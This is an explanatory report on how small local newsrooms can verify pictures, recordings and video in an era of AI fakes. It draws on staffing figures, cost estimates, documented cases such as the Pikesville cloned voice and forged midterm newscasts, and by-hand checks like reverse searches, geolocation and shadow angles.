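# How Small Local Newsrooms Can Verify Images, Audio and Video in the Age of AI-Generated Media

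## What does verifying media mean, and who does it in a local newsroom?

Media verification means establishing whether a photograph, video or sound recording shows what someone says it shows. Newspapers and broadcasters have always had to do some of it, and they have had to do far more since the public began sending in phone footage of fires, floods and arrests. Generative AI, software that produces images, sound or video on request, has now shifted the balance of effort between faking and checking. In *Holding the Line*, a Princeton report that grew out of a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue that faking has become easy while checking remains slow and will probably get slower. They add that anyone can now dismiss a real recording as machine-made with almost no effort, and the advantage gained this way is called the liar's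 dividend.

A local newsroom is a news organisation that serves a town, county or region, usually without staff dedicated to visual verification. It might be a weekly paper, a radio or television station, or a two-person website. When a reader emails in a clip of a police chase, the person who opens the email may well have to write the story too.

Misleading media differ in how much AI was used to make them. Synthetic media are images, audio or video generated entirely by AI, such as a realistic picture of a school fire that never happened. AI-edited media are real recordings that someone has partly changed with AI. The change may be cosmetic, such as brightening a dark street, or it may alter the meaning, such as removing a weapon from someone's hand. Falsely captioned media can be unaltered recordings presented with the wrong place or date, such as a photograph of a flood two states away,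 or from several years ago, posted as tonight's flood in town. These need no AI, so a newsroom that checks only whether AI made a picture will miss them.

Checking a media file involves both authentication, which establishes where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it, and verification, which establishes that it shows what its sender or caption claims. Schellmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of missile debris outside a school in Israel. An investigator could confirm that the photograph is authentic, meaning that a camera took it and nobody has tampered with it, and still not know whether the fragment belonged to an Iranian missile or fell at that school on the day in question. The New York Times journalists who covered the story talked to experts about where the fragment came from, because they could not have learned this from the file alone.

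Conversely, a clip that has passed through four phones and a messaging app may carry no trace of its origin and still show exactly what the sender says it shows. A reporter who recognises the petrol station in the background and rings its owner can get a long way towards verifying the event without authenticating the file.

A newsroom can use four kinds of help to verify media. Checks by hand are those a reporter can do online, by phone or in person, such as searching for earlier copies of a picture or calling the person who filmed it. Detectors are programs that estimate from a file's content whether AI made or altered it. When a detector labels a real file as AI-made, the error is called a false positive. Provenance records show who or what made a file, when, and how it changed. Verification networks are groups of organisations that share checks, experts or tools.

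The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open technical standard for signed provenance records, which the public sees under the name Content Credentials. The signed block of data that holds a file's Content Credentials is called its manifest. A watermark is a signal hidden in the image, sound or video itself, which software can look for later. Detectors, manifests and watermarks help mainly with authentication, so answering the missile or flood question still requires somebody to find out what happened.

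### How many people there are to do it

About 5,400 American newspapers survive, down 40% from nearly 9,000 in 2004, according to the annual count of local news outlets by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school (Local News Initiative, *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss*, 2026). They make up 65% of local outlets. Most are weeklies, and fewer than 900 are dailies, even counting those that print only three times a week. Another 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026.

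Some places now have no local newsroom to verify a video. Medill's researchers count 238 counties without any source of professional, locally based news, 26 more than a year earlier, according to the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). In the previous edition, they found 1,524 counties with only one source left, according to PRSA's summary, *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025). Medill's researchers also identified 287 startups between 2022 and 2026, but most of the new digital outlets target cities, as Fischer (2026) notes in *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive*.

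Ownership is more concentrated in local television than in local newspapers. Medill counted commercial TV newsrooms for the first time in 2026 and found 678, after merging stations that share a newsroom and broadcast the same coverage. The ten largest owners control 75% of these newsrooms, while the ten largest newspaper owners control less than a quarter of local papers. A station in a large group has a head office that could, at least in principle, pay for a specialist verification desk, whereas an independent weekly has to rely on its own resources.

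Fortune (2025), citing Medill's 2025 edition, reported nearly 42,000 working journalists nationwide, 29% of them at newspapers. That is about 12,000 newspaper journalists, or slightly more than two for each of 5,400 papers. This average is crude and combines figures from two editions of the count. Large metropolitan papers employ much more than their share of these journalists, so the typical weekly probably has fewer than that average.

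A separate measure adjusts for how much local reporting each person actually does. Muck Rack, a company that maintains a database of journalists, and the non-profit coalition Rebuild Local News calculate "local journalist equivalents" from how often people publish, for what type of outlet and about which places, with allowances for part-timers and for people who write for several outlets. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) gives a national average of 7.8 per 100,000 residents, against roughly 40 in 2002. About 70% of counties fall below even that average. In a county of 25,000 people the average works out at two full-time journalists, for everything from the school board to the football. (The index put the figure at 8.2 a year earlier, but its compilers have since changed the method and warn against reading much into the difference.)

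For example, The Southern Illinoisan, a regional paper in Marion, Illinois, publishes online every day and prints three editions a week. According to the Local News Initiative, it has three news reporters and two sports reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

BBC Verify, the British broadcaster's verification operation, is much larger. *BBC unveils Verify team of 60 journalists* (Maher, 2023) described it at launch as a team of investigative journalists with its own brand and its own area of the London newsroom. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* (2026) still put it at roughly 60 reporters, 20 times the news reporting staff of the Southern Illinoisan. At the American average in the Local Journalist Index, an area with 60 full-time local journalists would have about 770,000 people.

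The BBC serves a country and much of the world, so nobody should expect a county paper to match it, and BBC Verify may be shrinking. *BBC Verify's greatest hits* (2026), a hostile column in The Spectator Australia in May, repeated a Times report that the BBC had paused the team's live blog and would not restart it. A month later, *BBC to cut hundreds of jobs in Britain* (2026) in The Straits Times reported, citing the Financial Times, that the BBC planned to cut hundreds of jobs across its news division. It is unclear how many of those jobs were in Verify. Even at half its launch size, the team would be much larger than the entire staff of most local papers.

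### What local journalists report about checking

The headline figures from Medill and the Local Journalist Index count outlets and people. They don't show how many local journalists have had any training in checking a video, which tools they have, or whether they would trust their own judgement. The evidence on those questions is much thinner and comes from interviews and single cases.

In Germany, where the number of local newsrooms is also slowly falling, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 journalists between June and August 2025 for *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*. The journalists had 19 years' experience on average. They were recruited by email from local and regional papers within 100 kilometres of the researchers' base in western Germany, and had recently written hard news rather than sport or entertainment. In interviews averaging about 47 minutes, they discussed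 how they used data and AI, worked through an imagined assignment on local crime statistics, and watched videos of two prototype tools that collect police reports automatically. The researchers then sorted the transcripts by theme.

They used AI mostly for headlines, summaries, transcription and ideas. They rarely used it to verify content, because they did not trust the output, worried about data safety and expected it to invent things. Five called fact-checking a heavy burden, and three said they would not rely on AI for it, though two others thought AI might help spot fakes. Several said that checking AI's answers doubles the work AI was meant to save, which one called an efficiency trap. Eight expected that journalists would have to spend more time checking AI-generated material.

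Most of the interview participants also handed technical tasks to a more skilled colleague, and this pattern may matter more for pictures and recordings than anything they said about AI. One reporter, asked about finding online crime data, said he would look for someone else who could do it or leave it alone. A regional paper with an online desk may have such a colleague, but a two-person weekly does not. Most participants also relied on police statements and official reports, though some pointed out that the police make mistakes like anybody else.

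The study is limited as evidence on visual verification. Its interviews covered data and AI, and no one observed how participants would check a doubtful video. All 21 worked for newspapers in one part of one country, and people who agree to an interview about AI may be more curious about it than their colleagues. Six participants called for more training and hands-on experience with AI in general, not with checking pictures or recordings. Of the four who judged the training their newsroom already gave, two had found it useful and two insufficient. The interviews do support describing the participants as capable general reporters who regard technical checking as somebody else's job.

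In *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?*, Shreiner recounts a case from Madison, Wisconsin, that concerns training and rules more directly. In July 2025 the Wisconsin State Journal ran a front-page Sunday story about a downtown development plan. The story contained several factual errors and quotes from a source who did not exist. Later that day the paper replaced it with a re-reported version and a note blaming unauthorised use of AI. It then fired the reporter, Audrey Korte. The AI tool was Microsoft's Copilot, which the paper's owner, the newspaper chain Lee Enterprises, had installed on company machines. Korte told Isthmus, another Madison news organisation, that the paper had given her neither training nor a written AI policy.

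Isthmus had broken the story about its neighbour, and the episode prompted Isthmus editor Judith Davidoff to bring in Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He held two sessions with the staff on how they used AI and how they did not want to use it. When Shreiner wrote, Dodds was still drafting the policy for Isthmus to review. A third Madison paper, The Capital Times, was reading other organisations' policies and had not settled on one of its own. Dodds warns against simply copying a big paper's rules, because they suit a different audience and business, and the copy is too generic to guide anyone.

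Korte's story involved text produced by a reporter's own software, not a fake sent in by an outsider. An AI-use policy of the kind Isthmus wanted may not help an editor who receives a suspicious voicemail. Still, the case shows that such rules can come about in a small newsroom after somebody else's public embarrassment, with a university supplying labour the newsroom lacked. It also weakens the hopeful point about ownership, because the State Journal belonged to a chain with the means to put AI on every desk, yet by Korte's account no training came with it.

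### Why each check costs a small newsroom more

Authentication and verification take extra steps, specialist knowledge, tools and databases, and sometimes dedicated staff. Schellmann and colleagues conclude that mostly only the largest and best-funded organisations can afford them. They base this on workshop participants' experience rather than financial records, but the economics are easy enough to work out.

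Much of the expense is fixed. Call F the hours a reporter spends in a year on being able to verify at all: taking a course, learning the tools, keeping up with what the fakes look like now. Call v the hours that one file takes, and n the number of files the reporter checks in the year. Each check then costs

F/n + v

If F is 40 hours, an invented but plausible figure, it adds under two and a half minutes per file for a specialist who checks 1,000 files a year, and four hours per file for a local reporter who checks ten. Subscriptions also cost more per file when a newsroom checks fewer files. An editor may reasonably decide to skip the training, but the newsroom is then unprepared for its one serious fake of the year. The newsroom also has other expenses to cover, such as newsprint, whose price rose nearly 18% over the past year, according to the Local News Initiative.

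Rare use also raises v, because a reporter who uses a skill only ten times a year gets slow at it. The skill also goes out of date. Barbara Whitaker, the verification editor at the Associated Press, told Digiday that some of the old signs of a fake, such as too many fingers, no longer exist. Her team sees enough fakes to notice when a sign stops working. A reporter who took a workshop two years ago and has hardly used it since may still check for extra fingers and pass a fake because the hands look normal.

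If one of the Southern Illinoisan's three news reporters spends a day verifying a video, the paper loses a third of its news reporting for that day, while a team of 60 would lose less than 2%. A small newsroom also tends to lack a second opinion. Schellmann and colleagues observe that on deadline most news organisations ask reporters to check their own work. In a large newsroom, a colleague nearby can at least point out that the shadows look wrong. In a very small one, the person deciding whether a clip is real may also have found it and want to run it, and may still have print pages to finish.

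Verifying each file is likely to take everyone longer. Reporters used to settle doubts by checking a website, a document or a voice on the phone. Schellmann and colleagues point out that each of these can now be fabricated too, so reporters increasingly have to confirm the facts that a claim depends on before they can confirm the claim itself.

Local newsrooms do have one advantage in verification. A reporter who has lived in a town for 20 years knows which way the river floods and who runs the corner shop, and can often be at the scene in ten minutes. Several of the German interviewees saw talking to people as what they did best, and it may work better than any software for checking a falsely captioned picture of the high street. But the advantage shrinks with distance. Molly Parker, a former Southern Illinoisan reporter, told the Local News Initiative that in the region's far-flung counties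 "no one's getting there routinely".

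## How do AI fakes reach local newsrooms?

A fake picture of a local landmark should be the easiest kind for a local newsroom to check, because someone can drive over and look. In November 2026, an AI-generated image of a collapsing bridge near Wyoming, Michigan, worried police and neighbours. Dunmire (2026) reported for the local station FOX 17 that the image was fake and looked at how such fakes could strain the police response, in *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns among police*.

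A fake image can cause disruption before a reporter can check it. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in the north-west of England, a picture on social media seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which owns the track, learned of the picture at 12:30 a.m. and stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge. The line fully reopened at about 2 a.m., after delays to 32 trains. A BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which flagged areas that might have been manipulated. A BBC reporter also went to the bridge and found it undamaged, which was much stronger evidence than the chatbot's result.

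### Pictures from the public, from colleagues and from the police

Most of the embarrassing pictures that local stations are known to have put out in 2026 came through their own staff. Many editors worry instead that a stranger will email a synthetic picture of a storm or a crime, and that the station will air it and correct it too late.

WGN in Chicago apologised in July for illustrating a report on football coach Kyle Shanahan's recovery from a car crash with a joke picture of him as the elderly senator Mitch McConnell (TMZ, *WGN Apologizes For Airing Meme With Kyle Shanahan as Mitch McConnell*, 2026). The station told TMZ that the mistake was not malicious. People make memes like this with both AI and ordinary photo software, and the method hardly mattered to WGN's viewers.

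In October, WFSB in Hartford, Connecticut, posted a very odd picture of Pope Leo on social media and left it up for days. *What the Heck?!* (2026), a post on the television news trade blog FTVLive, called it "very bad AI". That is one blogger's judgment, and nobody seems to have established where the picture came from. If the blogger is right, the station published a synthetic image of one of the most photographed men in the world.

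When Brendan Keefe, an investigative reporter at WANF in Atlanta, posted about covering the Enron scandal 25 years earlier, he apparently used AI to sharpen a genuine old photograph. FTVLive's *That Pesky AI Label* (2026) reports that the post was then labeled "Made with AI". The edit seems to have been cosmetic, but a reader who saw only the label could fairly have concluded that the whole scene was synthetic.

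A newsroom can publish a fake even in a fact-check. In October, Axios, a national news site that also publishes local newsletters, tried to debunk a claim that a Somali candidate had spoken in front of an upside-down American flag. Slager (2026) says in a hostile opinion column, *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’*, that Axios used an AI image as its evidence. A reporter who already believes a claim is false may be less careful about checking a picture that seems to disprove it.

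These cases don't rule out the feared sequence, because a small outlet can delete a Facebook post or swap a picture on its website without telling anyone, leaving little trace of the error.

Officials also send out AI-edited pictures, a problem for reporters who rely on police material, as most of the German interviewees did. In an opinion piece for the journalism institute Poynter (2026), Adam Rose describes how, after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, a Utah sheriff's office used Facebook to promote a "much clearer image of the suspect" than the media had shown. The office later admitted that AI seemed to have altered the picture, and that this could distort glasses and shirt decals and make skin look waxy. A neighbour might recognise a suspect by such details.

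In January 2026, the White House shared a photograph of a protester arrested in Minneapolis that had been digitally altered to add tears and darken her skin. Poynter notes that millions of people had seen the picture on X by the time several news outlets exposed the change. A local paper that took the image from the official account would have printed a false picture even though it knew the source.

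### Recordings of people known only locally

A suspicious recording of a school principal is harder to check than one of a president, because there may be only a few assembly speeches and a voicemail greeting to compare it with, rather than thousands of hours of the real voice. The best-documented American case comes from Pikesville, Maryland, but it is now dated because voice cloning has since become cheaper and better.

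In January 2024, three teachers at Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, received a recording by email. In it, a voice that sounded like the principal, Eric Eiswert, made racist and antisemitic remarks about students and the local community. Police said one of the teachers passed it on to a student, news media and the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The school district put Eiswert on leave. He received threats, and police kept watch at his house. His union said early on that the recording was made with AI, but many people did not believe the union.

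The police took about 14 weeks, until late April, to say publicly that the recording was a fake. They had consulted two outside forensic analysts. One found traces of AI-generated content that a person had edited afterwards, and the other found that someone had spliced several recordings together. Police also traced the email account to the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. Eiswert had been looking into whether Darien had misused school money, and police believed the recording was revenge.

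In April 2025, Darien entered an Alford plea to a misdemeanour charge of disrupting school operations, meaning he accepted that the prosecution had enough evidence to convict him but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

No newsroom could have waited 14 weeks for forensic results, and few could have obtained the email records. But a local reporter might have learned that the principal and a member of his staff were in a dispute about money, which an audio laboratory could not have discovered. The dispute would have been a good reason to hold off treating the recording as real, though it would not have proved that it was fake.

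### Forged newscasts

In the last days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, forgers attributed false stories to two local television stations. A forgery like this goes straight to the public with the station's logo on it, and the newsroom may learn of it only when somebody calls to ask whether the story is true.

One forgery imitated WOIO, known as Cleveland 19. The fact-checking site Lead Stories debunked it in *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026). The one-minute clip opens with real footage of the anchor Nichole Vrsansky from a newscast of 21 October, and its first few words nearly match hers. She then discussed an attack ad against Amy Acton, a candidate for governor of Ohio, but in the forgery an AI-generated voice describes invented allegations that Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, had sexually assaulted four former staff members.

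The real newscast was still on YouTube, so the fact-checkers could play it side by side with the fake. Both showed the same time and temperature in the corner of the screen. Searches of the station's website and of news sites found no such story, and a detector put the chance of AI-generated speech at 88.4%. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies AI fakes, called the clip a "fairly low-tech fake".

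Different groups took between a few hours and two days to expose the clip. An account on X posted it just before 7 p.m. UTC on 26 October, and the Gnida Project, an anonymous research group, called it a Russian fake that day. A second account posted it more than seven and a half hours after the first. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news outlets, reported on the clip on the 27th, and Lead Stories published its own check on the 28th. X suspended the first account, but copies of the clip survived.

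Some of the people harmed were not candidates. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Haya Akbik, who had interned for Brown several years earlier. Her picture appeared in the clip, and she said any claims attributed to her in it were "completely made up". On 27 October the AP could still find copies of that clip or of a similar fake about a Texas candidate, some with hundreds of shares.

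WABI, a station in Maine, had its turn on 28 October. An account on X posted what looked like a WABI report that Troy Jackson, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, had threatened to cut disobedient staff in half with his logging axe. By the next day the station's general manager, Kim Petry, had answered a query from fact-checkers, as Lead Stories' *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026) recounts. She wrote that the clip was fabricated, that it seemed to use a synthetic voice and that WABI had neither produced nor aired it. The station had asked X to remove it. (The same detector rated the speech 99.1% likely to be AI-generated and the video only 12.3%, which would fit real pictures under a new soundtrack.)

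A station needs little forensic skill to expose a fake of its own broadcast, because it knows what it aired. Getting the denial to the people who saw the clip is much harder, since they may live far from Maine and never watch the station. WABI told viewers to check its reporting on its website and official accounts, which helps those who already have doubts.

The evidence that the Cleveland clip came from Russia is decent but circumstantial. NewsGuard judged from the clip's format and the way accounts spread it that it "appears to be the handiwork" of Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian influence operation known for staged videos and for imitating news outlets. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign propaganda at Clemson University, told the AP that the same network was likely responsible, because the accounts that shared the new material had also shared the network's earlier fakes. The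 Russian embassy did not respond to the AP, and has previously denied interfering in American elections.

The evidence linking the WABI clip to the operation is weaker. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) attributes the clip to the operation, but YAC News is an advocacy site and the article has no named author. Lead Stories mentions no Russian link in its check. The clip closely resembles the Cleveland one, but a copycat could have made it.

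France's agency for detecting foreign interference counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, according to YAC News. NewsGuard's *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) found that Russian influence operations, with Storm-1516 prominent among them, overtook official state media in 2025 as the largest source of Russian false claims about the war in Ukraine.

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how one of these fakes spread. A new account with few followers posted two videos accusing another Senate candidate. Fifteen accounts that Linvill had flagged as bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos, and others then posted it in replies to politicians and journalists. One of the videos had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. View counts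 don't show how many people believed a video, and Linvill doubts that such clips change many minds, though he thinks they can reinforce what people already believe. But the replies to journalists can bring a clip into a newsroom, and by the time a local reporter sees it there, it looks like something everybody is talking about.

Political groups have gone further and invented whole local outlets. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified at least six sites run by One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, in states with important Senate races. One of them, the Alaska Navigator, registered its web address in March 2026 but carried an article dated January, which its operators had added with a dummy-content generator. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) described pro-Democratic sites of unknown origin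 aimed at key House races. ChatGPT drew on these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

Reporters who are unsure about a clip often check whether another local outlet has the story, and one of these sites, with a name like Ohio Pulse, could give them false confirmation. The name will sound plausible in a county whose real paper closed years ago.

### Invented contributors and cloned journalists

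The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published an opinion column about the gig economy and later admitted that its author was invented and AI had written it. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that the editors suspected nothing about the writer until an invoice arrived under a different name. Wired, a far bigger publication, had caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way a year earlier.

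The column was text, but a photograph or clip from an invented freelancer would arrive through the same email account. In both cases, a routine payment query exposed the person after editors had missed the deception. A small newsroom that welcomes free contributions has no invoice to prompt such a query.

A fabricated source can also come from inside the newsroom, as at the Wisconsin State Journal. A large staff doesn't prevent this. Tobitt notes that The New York Times published an AI summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him.

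Forgers also copy the faces and voices of real journalists. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who were targeted by such fakes between December 2023 and December 2025, or about four a month. RSF's *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* describes the documented cases as only the visible part of a much larger phenomenon. The number of fakes may be far higher than the number of journalists, since RSF writes of a journalist having to deal with hundreds of them. The Cleveland forgery showing Nichole Vrsansky appeared ten months after the count ended.

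RSF recommends continuously monitoring journalists' names online to catch attacks early, and thinks one dedicated employee could do this with the right tools. A small paper has nobody to spare for that and will more likely hear about an AI clone of one of its reporters from a reader.

### Real video that people call fake

Days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, video surfaced of an earlier encounter between him and Department of Homeland Security officers. The video was genuine. Many people replying to it on social media insisted it was AI-generated, and journalists scrambled to answer them, Poynter reports.

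People there had some reason to be wary. The White House's altered picture of the protester came from the same city in the same month, as did AI images that supposedly "unmasked" the immigration agent who had shot Renee Good, another Minneapolis resident. The software had invented the part of his face that the mask covered. Someone who had seen those pictures could reasonably, though mistakenly, doubt the Pretti video.

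It isn't clear that anyone benefited from a liar's dividend here, and nobody has measured how many viewers believed the comments. The documented harm is the time the journalists lost. Rose argues in the Poynter piece that this collapse of trust in real evidence is a greater long-term danger than the fakes. He may be right, but he is a fellow at a laboratory that works on authenticating digital records, so he has a professional interest in the answer.

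His evidence that politicians already exploit such doubt is less convincing. When a reporter raised the president's repeated confusion of Greenland with Iceland, which cameras had recorded, the White House press secretary flatly denied it without mentioning AI. A better example of doubt slowing real news is the photograph Donald Trump posted online of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in handcuffs. Journalists hesitated over it, partly because Trump had posted AI-manipulated images before.

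The principal's union correctly said the Pikesville recording was AI-generated, but commenters in Minneapolis were wrong when they said the same about the Pretti video. Such a claim gives a local editor a reason to check, but on its own it is little help in predicting the result.

### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI fakes fool local newsrooms. Press Gazette's tracker lists only known cases, so it over-represents outlets that are big enough for outsiders to notice or honest enough to admit their mistakes. Calculating a rate would require at least three numbers: how many files a newsroom receives from the public, what share of them are AI fakes, and what share of the fakes it catches. Suppose a station receives 500 pictures a year, 2% of them are AI fakes, and it catches nine in ten. If it publishes every fake it misses, it will run one a year. These figures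 are invented, and real ones could easily make the answer ten times larger or smaller.

The limited evidence on how common AI fakes are compared with older tricks is national and dates from 2024. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected falsehoods about that year's presidential election and found that "cheap fakes", which need no AI, appeared about seven times as often as AI-generated content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the major elections of 2024, though it had an obvious interest in a low number. Both counts cover only what somebody chose to check and predate the tools now in use. The share has very likely risen since then, but it would have to rise a long way before AI fakes outnumbered real footage with a false caption.

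Such footage was still spreading in the week of the forged newscasts. One video supposedly showed a Trump supporter who had been stabbed outside a rally in Chillicothe, Ohio, on 28 October. Two days later, Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show A Trump Supporter Who Was Stabbed* (2026) debunked the claim with just a call to the Chillicothe police, whose spokesperson said there was no stabbing and that a pocketknife had snagged on clothing.

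## How can reporters check a picture, video or recording by hand?

One phone call settled the question about the Chillicothe stabbing because the police knew what had happened at the rally. A clip of something the police did, or of a street that nobody in the newsroom recognises, is harder to check. The usual checks need a browser, a phone and sometimes a car. Most can prove that a caption is wrong but not that it is right, so reporters combine several.

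Reporters should save a file before checking it. In a guide to visual investigations, Poynter (2026) advises saving it immediately and in its original form, because people delete posts and platforms compress what they host. Free services such as the Wayback Machine keep a copy of the page. Downloading a video is better than recording the screen, which lowers the quality and loses the metadata stored in the file.

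### Who filmed it?

To find the first upload, a reporter searches the main platforms for distinctive words and place names, then works back to the earliest post. Brenna Smith of the Wall Street Journal did this for the videos of Alex Pretti's killing, searching Facebook, X, Telegram and Reddit. She says in Storybench's *How an open-source investigation by the Wall Street Journal* that finding the footage was easy and the hard part was working out who had posted it first and when.

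An early upload date can prove a caption false. For example, a video posted in 2022 can't show tonight's flood. A recent date is much weaker evidence that a caption is true, since the earliest copy a reporter can find may not be the original, and many clips start in private group chats that searches can't reach.

Smith calls contacting the person who first posted the material the "gold standard". The reporter can ask where they were standing and what happened before and after, and get the original file from the phone rather than a copy that a messaging app has compressed. The reporter can also ask for other shots taken around the same time. Someone who photographed a fire usually has several, some of them bad, while someone who copied the picture from Facebook has only one. This test is less reliable now that AI can produce a series of matching shots, so a reporter who still has doubts should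 ask to meet the person at the spot.

Often nobody replies. In Minneapolis, every newsroom was looking for the same few people, many of whom had just watched a man die. Officials can be unhelpful too. After an immigration agent killed Renee Good, a clip appeared that seemed to show the agent's view. FOX journalists asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) whether the clip was authentic and whether an officer had filmed it. The department replied with only a link to the clip, which it had already reposted, according to FOX6's *Minneapolis ICE shooting*.

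### Has it appeared before, and where was it taken?

A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture. The reporter uploads the picture, or a still from a video, to Google or TinEye and gets results in seconds. This is the best quick check for old footage with a new caption. But finding no match only means that the search engine has not indexed a copy, which is equally likely for a new photo or a new fake. Cropping or mirroring a picture can also prevent a match.

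When a match turns up, reporters need to compare the two pictures closely. Henk van Ess, who trains newsrooms in online investigation, gives an example in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*. Someone had taken a 2004 photograph of an American soldier and added a patch and several flags. A reporter who found the original and only glanced at it might conclude that the altered picture was old but real.

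Geolocation, which means matching landmarks to maps, requires a few fixed features in the frame. Reporters can check shopfronts, road markings and utility poles against Google Street View, and Google Earth Pro has older satellite images that can show whether a building existed on the claimed date. The investigative group Bellingcat has a free tool that searches map data for combinations of nearby features, such as a church, a bridge and a petrol station. AI chatbots can also suggest a location. Bellingcat tested 24 language models, and Google's AI Mode did best, but the researchers still want a person to confirm the answer, Poynter reports.

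Street imagery may be years old, and some rural roads have none. A correct location can also make a fake more believable. One AI-generated video supposedly showed an Israeli missile hitting Evin Prison in Iran. Its maker had generated it from a 2023 photograph, so the buildings would probably have matched a map. The shrubs were leafless even though the scene was supposed to be in summer, which was one clue that the video was fake.

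Reporters should look up maps themselves rather than accept a screenshot. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) recounts how Google briefly added an image generator to Google Earth in 2026 that could produce fake satellite views, then withdrew it after criticism.

### When was it taken?

Reporters can roughly check a picture's date against archived weather records. If the records show heavy rain on the date in the caption but the roads in the picture are dry, there is good reason to doubt the caption. Wet roads wouldn't confirm the date, since they would fit many other days too.

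Shadows can be more exact. Suppose a vertical post 2 m high on level ground casts a shadow 3.46 m long. The post and its shadow are two sides of a right-angled triangle, so the sun's height above the horizon is

arctan(2 / 3.46) ≈ 30°

The reporter compares this with the sun's known height at the claimed place and time, which the free website SunCalc provides. Suppose the caption gives the place and time as Minneapolis at 1:20 p.m. on 20 March. The sun is then at its highest for the day, about 45°, and the post's shadow should be only 2 m long, so the caption must be wrong about the time, the date or the place. If only the time is wrong, the picture was taken at about 10:20 a.m. or 4:20 p.m., when the sun is at 30°. The shadow's direction shows which, since it points roughly north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon.

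The same calculation can rule out a whole season. In the week before Christmas, the sun in Minneapolis never rises above about 22°, so the shadow would be at least 5 m long all day. The calculation can't distinguish March from late September, when the sun follows almost the same path.

If the measured shadow is up to 10% too long or too short, the sun's angle could be anywhere from 28° to 33°, a range of about 35 minutes on that March afternoon. If the ground slopes down by 5° along the shadow, the sun's true height is nearer 34°. Photographs also foreshorten distances, so a ruler held against the screen won't give accurate lengths. A local reporter can fix some of these errors by going to the post with a tape measure.

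Metadata, the information stored inside a file, may give the time, the device and sometimes the coordinates. Anyone can see some of it by right-clicking and choosing "Properties" on a PC or "Get Info" on a Mac. It can expose a caption quickly, but a phone's clock may be wrong and free software can rewrite the entries. Social media platforms regularly strip metadata, as Schellmann and colleagues point out, so its absence is no sign of a fake. (Signed metadata is harder to alter unnoticed.)

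### How several videos became one account in Minneapolis

Even a genuine clip can mislead. Van Ess recalls a nanny, Claudia Muro, who spent 29 months in jail because a security camera's low frame rate made gentle movements look violent. A second angle or an independent witness is the best protection against this kind of mistake.

The Minnesota Star Tribune, the state's largest newspaper, used footage from many angles to reconstruct two killings by federal agents in January 2026. In one, agents shot Pretti shortly after 9 a.m. on 24 January. DHS said he had approached officers with a handgun and "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him. Less than 13 hours after the shooting, the paper published *Video shows agent disarming Pretti right before shots fired* (2026), which goes through three bystander videos action by action. The videos show Pretti holding a phone, and an agent in a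 grey jacket emerging from the struggle with a gun just before the first shot.

The paper was just as clear about what it couldn't determine from the footage. The gun resembled the one DHS said it had recovered from Pretti, but the paper couldn't tell whose it was or whether Pretti was holding anything when the first shot was fired. The article was bylined by one reporter, Walker Orenstein, who normally covers energy and natural resources.

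Video journalist Amanda Anderson synchronized the clips on an editing timeline by matching the spikes that the gunshots made in their soundtracks. When an agent's back blocks the view in one clip, a reporter can then switch to another clip at the same moment. The alignment can be slightly off because sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel 34 m, so a phone that much further away records the shot about three video frames late. This delay can matter here because the Washington Post found that less than a second passed between the removal of the gun and the first shot.

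The Star Tribune later reviewed more than six videos along with eyewitness accounts. FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) compares the newspaper's findings with those of the New York Times, the Washington Post, CNN and Hearst Television. None of the five outlets found footage of Pretti brandishing the gun. But they were largely studying the same videos, so their agreement is mainly evidence that they interpreted the videos correctly. FactCheck.org cautioned that federal agents had body-camera footage that nobody outside government had seen.

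The paper published an early analysis of the 7 January killing of Renee Good within 16 hours, while bystander videos were still emerging. *How a 40-second encounter led an ICE agent to shoot and kill* (2026), published three days after the shooting, combined several videos with eyewitness interviews and message logs from protesters. One message about the shooting was timestamped 9:37 a.m., which helped establish the order of events. An intern and a courts reporter share the byline, and the article credits two other journalists.

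The team suspected that Jonathan Ross, the agent who shot Good, had then left the scene, because they could follow his haircut from one video to the next. But they lost sight of him for a few frames between clips, so they didn't report their suspicion.

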